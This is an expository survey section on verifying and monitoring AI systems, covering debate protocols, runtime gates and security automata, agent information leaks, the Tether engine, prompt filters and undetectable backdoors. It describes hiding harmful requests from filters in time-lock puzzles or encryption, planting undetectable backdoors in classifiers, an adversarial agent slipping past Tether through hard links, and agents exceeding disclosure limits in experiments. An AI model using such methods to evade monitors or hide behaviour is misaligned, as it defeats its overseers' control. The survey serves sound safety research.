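4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 83. The verifier works out g(10, 3) = 53 for itself and rejects the claim.

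The verifier would have missed the lie only if it had happened to pick a number at which the prover's formula agreed with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, just as two different straight lines meet at most once. So a random choice from a large range almost always turns a false claim into another false claim with one variable fewer. When no variables are left, the verifier can check the claim by computing a single value. With 50 variables this takes 50 rounds. If each formula has degree at most 10 and the verifier chooses among 2⁶¹ numbers, the probability that it accepts a false claim is below one in a thousand trillion. Shamir extended the method to statements that alternate between "for every" and "there is", which is enough to express every problem in PSPACE.

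An honest prover in this protocol may need exponential time, because it has to know the true sums. Later *doubly efficient* protocols cover many polynomial-time computations, with a manageable amount of work for the prover and much less work for the verifier than repeating the computation. The verifier's work can be reduced even further with two provers that can't communicate. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a result for computations of any length T, in which the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input, plus a term that grows only with powers of the logarithm of T. The survey adds that companies behind blockchains such as Ethereum use methods descended from these.

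The methods only work if the problem has an exact mathematical definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE becomes false if the computation can consult a black box, such as a person who judges whether an email is misleading. The sum-check protocol partly shows why. It evaluates the polynomial at values such as x = 10, even though x originally stood for true or false. A formula has a value there, but a person who can judge whether an email is misleading can't say what happens when "misleading" equals 10.

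### Debate between two models

Two competing provers may be enough where one is not. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. Each system's training rewards it only for winning. The hope is that telling the truth is the best strategy, because the opponent will expose any lie.

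Debate can reduce a question that is too large for a judge to check to one that the judge can check directly. Suppose an assistant has sent about a million emails, too many for the judge to read, and one model, the defender, claims that exactly 10 of them leaked personal information. The defender must say how many of the 10 are in the first half of the emails and how many are in the second. If the total is false, at least one of these numbers is false, and a second model, the challenger, points to that half. The defender then splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single email, which the judge reads. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

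They prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in such a game gives the right answer. The proof is short because problems in PSPACE already have the form of a game. Any such problem can be written as the question "Is there a first move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on, after which the judge says yes?" The defender chooses the moves, and the challenger chooses the replies.

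Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since nobody expects trained models to play perfectly and people aren't algorithms. They regard it as an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their small experiment, two debaters saw the whole image of a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was by revealing a few pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, so this was a favourable case for debate.

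### The cost of being honest

The theorem assumes that an honest debater can compute anything. In the email example, the challenger has to know which half contains the false count. For harder questions, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to refute a lie that took little effort to tell.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid this by having the defender write out the whole argument. The challenger then points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that an honest model can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. For a contract drafted by a language model, a person would read a few sentences and the debaters would handle the rest.

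The method assumes that the defender can write the argument in steps that a careful person could judge, given enough time. This is demanding, because a model that submits a large change to a program would also have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, examines how little the judge in a debate has to read. In one example, the debate is about a computation made of simple logic gates. The defender writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads only that gate's number and the three values. For a computation with about a million gates, that is 23 bits, 20 for the number and 3 for the values. The paper also proves that for any problem that debate can decide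 efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

These theorems again give both debaters unlimited computing power, and they count bits rather than human effort. The answer to "is this email misleading?" is one bit, but a person may need an afternoon to reach it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also observes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. If a human judge gets the last email wrong, the wrong side wins the debate about all million emails.

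### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Splitting a claim into parts, as in the email example, saves the defender from writing everything out, but it also creates an opportunity for dishonesty. In 2020 Beth Barnes described arguments that both debaters know to be false, even though neither can find the false step. The problem had appeared in debate experiments before anyone had a theory of it.

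Suppose a defender claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. The defender divides the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. The challenger can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so at least one assertion must be false. But identifying a false assertion requires finding a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer for numbers of this size. The challenger therefore has to guess, and each further split makes it less likely that every guess will be right.

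*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns the challenger into an *estimator*, which gives each part of the argument a probability of being true. The other model, the prover, then has to pick one part and label its probability as too high or too low. The two models continue with that part, and at the end a human settles a small question. The prover receives a reward only if it was right about the direction of the error, and the reward is larger for larger errors.

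Suppose that exactly one of ten assertions is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator can maintain that the main claim is false while giving each assertion a 90% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true assertion, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A prover that can't find a flaw in the estimates therefore gains almost nothing from an obscure argument.

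This makes it harder for honest provers to defend correct arguments, because an estimator can now resist one by expressing slight doubt about each of its many parts. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments. An argument is stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. For a mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, because one wrong step invalidates the proof.

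The difference has a large effect on training. An honest prover has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, this is 1 in 4,096 if ρ is 4 and one in a trillion if ρ is 100, which is far too small to learn from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. The protocol doesn't need stability to defeat false arguments, so its errors tend to be rejections of true ones.

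The theorem is weaker than a verifier's soundness guarantee in other ways too. It concerns average rewards over many questions, which should steer training towards correct answers, but it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on any one question. Under the theorem, the estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but the bound contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Constructing it requires the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find it some other way. Such arguments are also easy to get wrong, and the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability.

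### Training models to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and to supply a certificate for it. The verifier is a fixed program written by people, so only the language model, which is the prover, learns.

To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, the model also outputs a classical certificate, the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid certificate, so the verifier never accepts it.

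A model trained only to answer was right 99.8% of the time but proved nothing. Amit and colleagues tested three ways of teaching it to produce certificates, each on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers with certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for certificates that pass | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

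The first model often gave the right answer but couldn't prove it. Training examples that showed intermediate steps helped most. The models also proved answers that needed longer calculations than those in their training examples, so they weren't merely copying the steps. Training with rewards was slower, taking about four million rounds, compared with 100,000 for either kind of example.

If the verifier accepts an answer from such a model, that answer is correct, even if the model is bad at similar questions or someone has tampered with it. If the verifier rejects the answer, the user knows not to rely on it. However, each kind of question needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model. The title of the conference version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), refers to the contrast between this guarantee for each answer and a guarantee of average accuracy.

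Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an application of their method. But the soundness comes from the verifier, not the training, so a reward for passing a programmer's tests shows only that the model's code passes those tests.

For questions without a handmade verifier, researchers have tried to train the verifier as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains one model, the prover, to convince another, the verifier, of a given answer, whether or not it is correct. The verifier is trained to judge correctly. If the prover commits to a strategy before the verifier does, the game can settle into useless solutions, but it has good solutions if the verifier goes first or both choose at once. Such training may also make answers worse, because the prover's answers have to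 be both correct and easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to solve the problem and another to turn the solution into a checkable form without changing the answer. If the answer is wrong, the second model should fail to find a convincing proof for it.

Experiments on debate have mostly used questions about short stories. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a judge that couldn't read the story answered more accurately when the debaters, which could read it, were trained to win. An earlier study with similar questions had found that debate didn't help judges, while another, from 2023, had found that it did. The 2023 team attributed the disagreement to its longer debates, to the fact that its judges couldn't see the story at all, and to the judges' freedom to ask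 questions. These experiments test whether debate helps a judge who lacks information. The complexity theorems are about a judge who has the full question but lacks the computing power to answer it, and hiding a story is a poor way to simulate that limit.

### Proving one answer and proving all future conduct

Every method in this section ends with a check the verifier can do alone, such as two divisions and a sum, one value of a polynomial, or one email. Such a check can often verify a claim about a single answer, but usually not a claim about everything an assistant will ever do.

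The cap rule is an exception if every payment goes through a counter, because a proof about a few lines of code then covers all future days. If a neural network alone decides what to pay, the proof would have to cover every email anyone might send, and nobody knows how to write a short certificate for that.

Debate has the same problem. To refute the claim that an assistant will never pay a fraudster, the challenger has to produce an email that makes it pay. If finding that email is as hard as factoring a large number, the challenger will fail to refute a false claim of safety. An estimator could respond by doubting the claim, but it could doubt a true claim just as easily. One exception makes a "never" claim false, so an argument that divides the possible emails into groups depends on every group, which makes it as unstable as an argument can be.

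A developer can ask for less by requiring a certificate with each action. For example, the assistant could submit the bank's numbered receipts for the day with every payment request, and the payment tool could confirm that none is missing and add them up. This proves only that the current payment stays within the cap, so each payment needs its own proof.

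## Which rules can a monitor enforce while the system is running?

A monitor that acts while the system is running does not need to predict whether the system will ever try to break a rule, which a verifier cannot always do. The assistant in the earlier example runs an arbitrary computation C and tries to pay a stranger $600 if C halts. No procedure can determine, for every C, whether the assistant will attempt the payment, but a gate on the payment tool only has to check each request when it arrives. If C never halts, the assistant never requests the payment, and if C halts, the gate compares the $600 request with the $500 cap and refuses it.

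The guarantee applies to the assistant and the gate together, and it holds whatever the assistant does, even if it was written to defeat the gate. The halting proof uses a program that contradicts a prediction about itself, but the gate makes no predictions. The assistant may contain a copy of the gate's code and compute exactly which requests the gate will refuse, but the gate still refuses them after they are made and before any money moves.

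### What a monitor can enforce by halting the run

Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules this approach can cover. His monitors watch a system's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. They know what the system has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Most of the security mechanisms then in the literature, including firewalls, worked in this way. Schneider showed that such a monitor has three limits:

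- It judges each run by itself, because it sees no other run.
- It can't count on later steps to put things right. If the run would be unacceptable were it to end now, the monitor has to halt it, since the system might stop there.
- It can reject a run only after a finite number of steps.

A rule that fits these limits is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a run enforces only safety properties.

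Not every safety property can be enforced by a monitor, as Schneider also notes. Consider the rule that the assistant never installs a program that would ever delete the user's files. This is a safety property, because each forbidden installation happens at a definite moment. But to decide whether to allow an installation, the monitor would have to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever delete those files, which is undecidable, like the halting problem. "Confirm every payment within an hour" is also a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because it can't keep time from passing, and stopping the assistant after 59 minutes would only prevent the confirmation.

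Schneider describes his monitors as small machines called *security automata*. One of them enforces the rule that a program sends no messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state, which allows no messages. The only information it needs to store about the past is whether the program has read a file.

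### Delaying and inserting actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change the run as well as halt it. *Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress an action while letting the program continue, or insert an action of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

One such rule is that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. In Ray's version, a single confirmation covers all earlier payments. When the assistant asks to pay, the edit automaton holds the payment until the assistant asks to send a confirmation, then releases the payment followed by the confirmation. If the assistant never asks to send one, the payment is never made and the rule holds. A compliant run still produces the same actions in the same order, only later.

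This works only if the assistant can continue as though the payment had gone through. Tool-using agents often need the result of one action before they can choose the next. For example, if the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, the assistant can't write it until the bank has processed the payment, but the automaton doesn't release the payment until the assistant has written the confirmation. To keep the actions in order, the automaton also has to hold back every email the assistant sends while the payment is held.

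### A gate that has to decide before the money moves

Ray's gate can't hold actions back, because it has to decide on each one as soon as the assistant proposes it, and an allowed action is final. Ray proves that, for any rule that permits at least one run, a program can be a gate that is both sound and transparent (never changing a compliant run) exactly when two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
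- Some procedure can determine, for every finite history of actions, whether the rule is still unbroken.

The first condition is Schneider's, and the second refines earlier work by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider. Ray extends these results to irreversible actions that carry unlimited data, such as names and amounts, and to rules that depend on yes-or-no facts supplied from outside. He also proves a narrower version for gates whose memory consists of registers and counters.

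If both conditions hold, building the gate is easy. It applies the procedure to the history plus the proposed action, and blocks the action if the rule would then be broken. The proof that a gate can enforce nothing else goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the rule isn't a safety property. Then there is an endless forbidden run whose every finite beginning could still turn into a permitted run. For the confirmation rule, one example is a payment followed by silence.
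2. Let the assistant propose the steps of this run one at a time. At each step, the gate has seen only a history that could belong to a permitted run, so transparency obliges it to allow the step.
3. The gate therefore allows every step, and the forbidden run goes through.

Ray's write-up has a slip in the last step. He defines soundness by violations that show in a finite history, and this run has none, so by his definition a gate that allows everything would be sound for the confirmation rule. The argument works if soundness means that the whole run obeys the rule. The second condition follows because the gate is the required procedure. We can test a history by feeding its actions to the gate and seeing whether it blocks any. Ray also proves that making random choices doesn't let a gate enforce rules that aren't safety properties.

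The payment cap meets both conditions, and the gate only needs to keep a running total for each recipient and day. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an assistant that could set the date could start a new day whenever it reached the cap. Another of Ray's rules is that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access. For this rule, the gate only needs to record whether the user has revoked access.

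The confirmation rule fails the first condition, but a developer can come close to enforcing it. A gate could refuse each new payment until the assistant has confirmed the previous one. This leaves at most one payment unconfirmed, but it isn't transparent, because it stops an assistant from making two payments and then confirming both. Alternatively, the developer could build the confirmation into the payment tool, so that a single call makes the payment and confirms it.

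### Why secrecy is out of reach

The secrecy rule requires that no message depend on a secret. This is a *hyperproperty*, meaning a requirement on the set of all runs a system can produce, and no test of one run at a time can express it. For example, if an assistant always tosses a coin to choose between "Tuesday" and "Thursday", its answer reveals nothing about whether the user's firm is about to buy its rival. If a monitor then blocks "Thursday" when the deal is on and "Tuesday" when it is off, every message that gets through is one the assistant could have sent without the monitor, but it now reveals whether the deal is on. Schneider points out that removing runs can never break a safety property, though it can break a rule about information flow.

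Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this to agents that may use information only for some purposes. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when the user is free but not why the user is busy. They compare two runs with the same free slots, in which the assistant offers 10 o'clock when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and 11 o'clock when that slot is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable by itself, but the difference between them depends on why the user is busy, which the assistant may not reveal.

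Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any of these violations. For any run, there could be a system that produces only that run, and it would be compliant because it has no second run that could differ from the first. Flagging the run would be a false alarm for that system, so the monitor can never flag anything. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and Pandey and colleagues say its ingredients are classical. But the result applies to every monitor of this kind, including one that uses a far more capable model than the agent.

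They also tested nine language models on such pairs of runs, using ten scenarios with three repetitions each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight of them never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked something in 3 of 30 cases, compared with 1 of 30 for harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation all 30 times and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it 17 times. Nothing was wrong with the single actions themselves, so approving them wasn't careless.

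Pandey and colleagues see three ways to detect such leaks. A monitor can compare runs as they happen, an auditor can compare collected samples afterwards, or the developer can accept false alarms. Comparison is less conclusive when the agent makes random choices, since two runs may then differ by chance. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file is an example of the third approach. It stops leaks from files, but also every harmless message the program would have sent after reading one.

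Developers can also prevent the leak instead of detecting it. If the part of the assistant that writes the reply receives only a table of free and busy times, the reply can't depend on why the user is busy. This requires an additional run, and the assistant loses any legitimate benefit of knowing the reasons. Developers could also remove the assistant's choice of slot by adding a rule that it must offer the earliest free one. An ordinary gate that can read the calendar can then check each offer individually.

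### Permitted actions that add up to a violation

A gate can also miss violations within a single run if it doesn't keep a long enough record of earlier actions. Many guards for agents check each tool call separately. A guard that only checks whether each payment exceeds $500 will let several smaller payments together exceed the daily cap. A review by Dantas and colleagues found that existing runtime monitors for language-model agents provide guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a task.

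Pandey and colleagues tested this with an agent based on Qwen3-30B. The user had agreed to share calendar information up to a certain total, and each disclosure was permissible by itself. With no guard, the agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked everything disclosed so far reduced this to 0 of 60 and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. An agent based on Gemma 4 never exceeded the total, even without a guard. The experiment shows that tracking earlier disclosures fixes the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

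Whole monitors combine more easily than permissions for single actions. If several monitors of Schneider's kind watch the same run, the run satisfies all their rules. A developer can therefore add a monitor for the daily total without rechecking the one for revoked access. The combined rules may still leave the agent with no permitted way to finish its task.

### Can a program check the rules themselves?

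People who write long lists of rules can mistakenly include one that never blocks anything, such as a rule that applies only when the day's total is both above $500 and below $400. Ray proves that no tool can find every such rule if the rule language is rich enough.

His proof uses a language with two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero. A short list of instructions and two such counters can carry out any algorithm. For any computation C, we can write rules that carry out one step of C each time the agent acts and forbid the action at which C halts. These rules can block an action exactly when C halts, so no procedure can determine, for every rule set, whether the rules can ever block an action. Enforcing the rules is still easy, because the gate only has to update two counters after each action.

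Ray also describes a restricted language in which the question is decidable. Its counters only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. The cap rule never needs to reset a total, because the gate starts a new one each day. Once a total has passed $500, the exact amount doesn't matter, so a program has only finitely many cases to examine. It needs to examine only one recipient, because every recipient has a separate total and the same rule. The problem is in PSPACE, so the analysis always finishes, though it may be slow in the worst case. The language can express spending caps, limits on actions per day, revocation of access, and the rule that a user must log in before seeing a file.

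The restricted language excludes a cap on a total that refunds can reduce, since that needs a counter that goes down. Analysing such a cap may still be possible, because the undecidability proof needs counters that can grow without limit, and this total never exceeds $500 while the rule holds.

### A policy engine for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to gate than payment tools because a command's text may not reveal what the command will do. An agent that runs a Python script may read, delete or upload any file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Google DeepMind, runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system before deciding whether to allow it. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system and checks each outgoing network request before releasing it. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the file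 changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether gives each file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and copies the label along with the data. In one example, an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copy made the report sensitive. The same rule works however many intermediate files the agent copies the data through.

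The rules are written in the proof language Lean, so whoever writes them can prove things about them. Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees for their own set of 24 rules, with a language model helping to write the proofs. One is that data labelled secret never leaves the local machines, whatever sequence of permitted actions the agent takes. Ray's undecidability theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, because it doesn't concern any single set of rules.

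The proofs concern simplified actions such as "copy" and "upload", and Tether must infer from the operating system's records which of these a command has performed. Sistla and colleagues could only test that step, not prove it correct. They ran an adversarial agent against early versions, and it succeeded in up to 40% of attempts, partly because Tether did not account for hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the agent no longer succeeded.

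In the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. For comparison, they replayed the same runs through Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
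| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules as text | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it can trace and model every action, which leaves out background processes and databases. Sistla and colleagues also refined the rules by trying them on benchmark runs, so the false-alarm rate may be higher elsewhere. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 involved commands such as a search through every file on the machine. Tether can detect that such a command opened a secret file but not whether the agent used the contents, so it treats the contents as used. The tracing also slows commands considerably.

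### Recognising the forbidden act

All these guarantees assume that the monitor can tell whether a proposed action is forbidden. Sometimes it can look up the answer. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built four gates that check each booking change proposed by an airline's customer-service agent against the database. With the small model GPT-4o mini, the gates raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, because some agents found a permitted solution after a gate blocked a wrong change. Nearly all of the improvement came from one gate, which checks whether a ticket may be cancelled, and all 161 of its blocks were correct.

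Another of the four was correct in only 5% of its blocks. Exact answers from a database therefore don't help much if the gate's rule poorly matches the airline's policy. Reddy and colleagues also designed the gates to let a change through whenever the gate crashes. This avoids needless blocks but gives up soundness, because an agent that can crash the gate can make any change.

Ray's rule forbids emailing personal information to people who aren't on an approved list. The gate can check the recipient exactly, but no database records whether the text contains personal information. Ray's theorem assumes that a correct answer is supplied from outside. In practice a language model has to supply it, and such models make mistakes. The theorem then guarantees only that no email the model marks as containing personal information goes to an unapproved recipient, which isn't the rule the user wanted.

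Labels like Tether's still require someone to judge which files are sensitive, but before the agent starts. They also don't help when a permitted action is harmful because of its content, such as when an agent inserts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues found that, among benchmark runs outside the main evaluation, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other could be judged only by understanding the content. For email, a developer can set an exact rule that forbids all messages to unapproved recipients. No language model then has to judge the text, but the assistant can't answer a harmless question from a stranger.

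## What can a monitor miss because it sees less or computes less than the model?

The language model that judges message content for a gate usually runs faster than the assistant and sees only part of what the assistant sees. Either difference can cause it to miss violations, even if the assistant always halts.

A limit is *computational* if the monitor has all the information it needs but too little time to work out the answer. For example, the product of two very large primes determines both primes, but finding them can take too long. A limit is *informational* if what the monitor sees fits more than one answer. An auditor who sees a $100 payment but not the payee can't work out whether the money went to the landlord or to a fraudster, however long they spend on it.

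### Filters that are much faster than the model

Developers often place a *prompt filter* in front of a model. This is a program that reads each request and rejects those likely to lead to harmful output. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that cheap filters can't protect every model. For any source of innocent prompts, there can be a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can separate the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem has five conditions:

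- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors.
- The innocent prompts vary a great deal. If users only ever sent the same ten requests, a filter could reject everything else.
- The filter has to let nearly all innocent prompts through, so it can't simply reject everything.
- Someone has built the model to solve such puzzles and act on the requests inside them.
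- The filter spends much less time on each prompt than the model does.

The proof uses a puzzle that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner published in 1996. The puzzle's creator picks two secret primes and publishes only their product n. The solver starts with a given number and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

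Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of this work. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the remainders of the powers of 2 on division by 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. This shortcut is still quick for a billion squarings and primes with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows how to avoid the squarings without knowing the primes. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before.

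The writer of a harmful prompt knows the primes, so they can lock a request inside a puzzle with little work. The model has time to do the squarings that open it, but a filter that runs for much less time doesn't. Even though the filter has the whole prompt, it can't tell it from an innocent one.

This result resembles the time-budget theorem, except that a single model defeats every fast filter, rather than each fast checker failing on a program written against it. The proof relies on an unproven assumption about puzzles. A large quantum computer would break the 1996 puzzle, but cryptographers have since designed others that may withstand such a computer.

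"Much faster" has a technical meaning that limits the theorem's practical reach. If the model takes about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε below 1. If ε were ½ and t were a trillion, the filters would use far fewer than a million steps. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that always uses a fixed fraction of the model's computing, such as the roughly one fifth that OpenAI estimates it uses for monitoring.

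### Filters as strong as the model

A filter with as much time as the model can open the puzzle. It can also run a copy of the model on the prompt, without giving the copy any tools, and inspect the answer. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would itself need checking, and that anyone with a trustworthy system of equal ability could use it instead of the untrusted model. The objection has some force, but a filter that opens puzzles well may still be bad at the assistant's job, and it doesn't need to be able to take actions.

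Two more theorems cover filters that may use any polynomial amount of time, including more than the model uses. In one, the writer of the harmful prompts shares a secret key with the model. In the other, the writer encrypts requests with a public key, and only the model has the matching private key. To recognise the harmful prompts, the filter would have to break the encryption. If the shared key is random, matches the message in length and is used only once, even unlimited computing power would not help a filter that lacks the key, because any message of that length could have produced the encrypted text.

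A filter on the model's answers avoids the difficulty in the puzzle theorem if harmful answers are easy to recognise, because by then the model has solved the puzzle and acted on the request openly. Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem on the limits of output filters, but their proof defines harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle that takes far longer than the model runs. Some consequences of an answer may be that hard to work out, but the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary harms, such as a leaked password, are that hard to recognise.

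Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is too broad. The gate that enforces the cap rule is outside the assistant, and it works whatever the prompt contains because it checks the payment, not the prompt.

### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

Limited computation can also hinder an inspector who examines the model itself. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval program. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. With its secret key, the company can slightly change any loan application so that the program approves it. The program works normally on all other applications, so it passes the bank's accuracy tests.

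The paper has two main results, each about a different kind of inspector. The first inspector can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that this inspector cannot find, in any feasible time, even one application on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. This requires only that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. An inspector who reads the code may notice the signature check, which the construction doesn't hide, but still can't produce a valid trigger.

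The other result holds even when the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain small networks. These have one hidden layer with random weights, and training sets only the final layer. The company follows the agreed training method but draws the random weights from a subtly different distribution. No efficient inspector can detect the difference unless it can also solve problems that cryptographers believe are hard. For one kind of network, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

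An observer who learns of one altered input can work out how to trigger the backdoor in these small networks on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Developers normally adjust a network's hidden layers during training, and it is not known whether this backdoor would survive that.

The result also limits verifiers. Suppose that a training method of this kind produces networks that no small change to the input can fool. A fast, sound verifier must still leave almost all of these honest networks uncertified. It never certifies a backdoored copy, because a small change can fool the copy on every input. If it certified a substantial share of the honest networks, it could therefore be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which no efficient procedure can do.

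### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 30 and 45, we choose a random number, say 17, and ask the program for 30 + 17, for 45 − 17, and then for the sum of the two answers. If all three answers are right, the result is 47 + 28 = 75. Each answer is wrong at most about 15% of the time, so all three are right more than half the time. If we repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, we almost always get the right sum.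 This works even if the program gets 30 + 45 wrong, because we never ask for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models that are accurate on average but may go wrong on inputs an attacker chooses. The defender queries the model on random inputs and combines the answers into essentially the same prediction a clean model would give. The defender doesn't need to see the weights. The method works only if the true answers nearly follow a simple mathematical form, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. For a question such as whether an email is misleading, nobody knows how to get the answer by combining answers about random emails.

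Backdoor defences are also limited in how general they can be. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers defence against a backdoor whose trigger is chosen at random. With unlimited computing time, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it. With limited time, defence can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes that include obfuscated programs, whose workings can't be read from their code. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so a defence that works for all of them seems unlikely.

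In some cases, the bank can take a simpler approach: supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company trained the model as agreed. It can check that proof using the methods for verifying supplied evidence with little computation. This only works if the company contributes nothing except computing power. If the company also designs the training, there is no agreed procedure to check.

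### Two models that agree on every test

Informational limits need no cryptography. Suppose the bank's inspector tests two payment assistants on three invoices, with the daily cap still at $500:

| Invoice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1: $100 | Pays | Pays |
| Test 2: $499 | Pays | Pays |
| Test 3: $600 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Real use: $600, marked "urgent" | Refuses | Pays |

Only model A keeps the cap rule, but A and B give identical results on the three tests, so a monitor that sees only those results can't tell them apart, however much computing it does. If there are ten possible invoices and a model either pays or refuses each one, the seven untested invoices leave 2⁷ = 128 different models that fit the same three results. A fourth test with an urgent invoice would separate A from B, but 64 models would still fit all four results.

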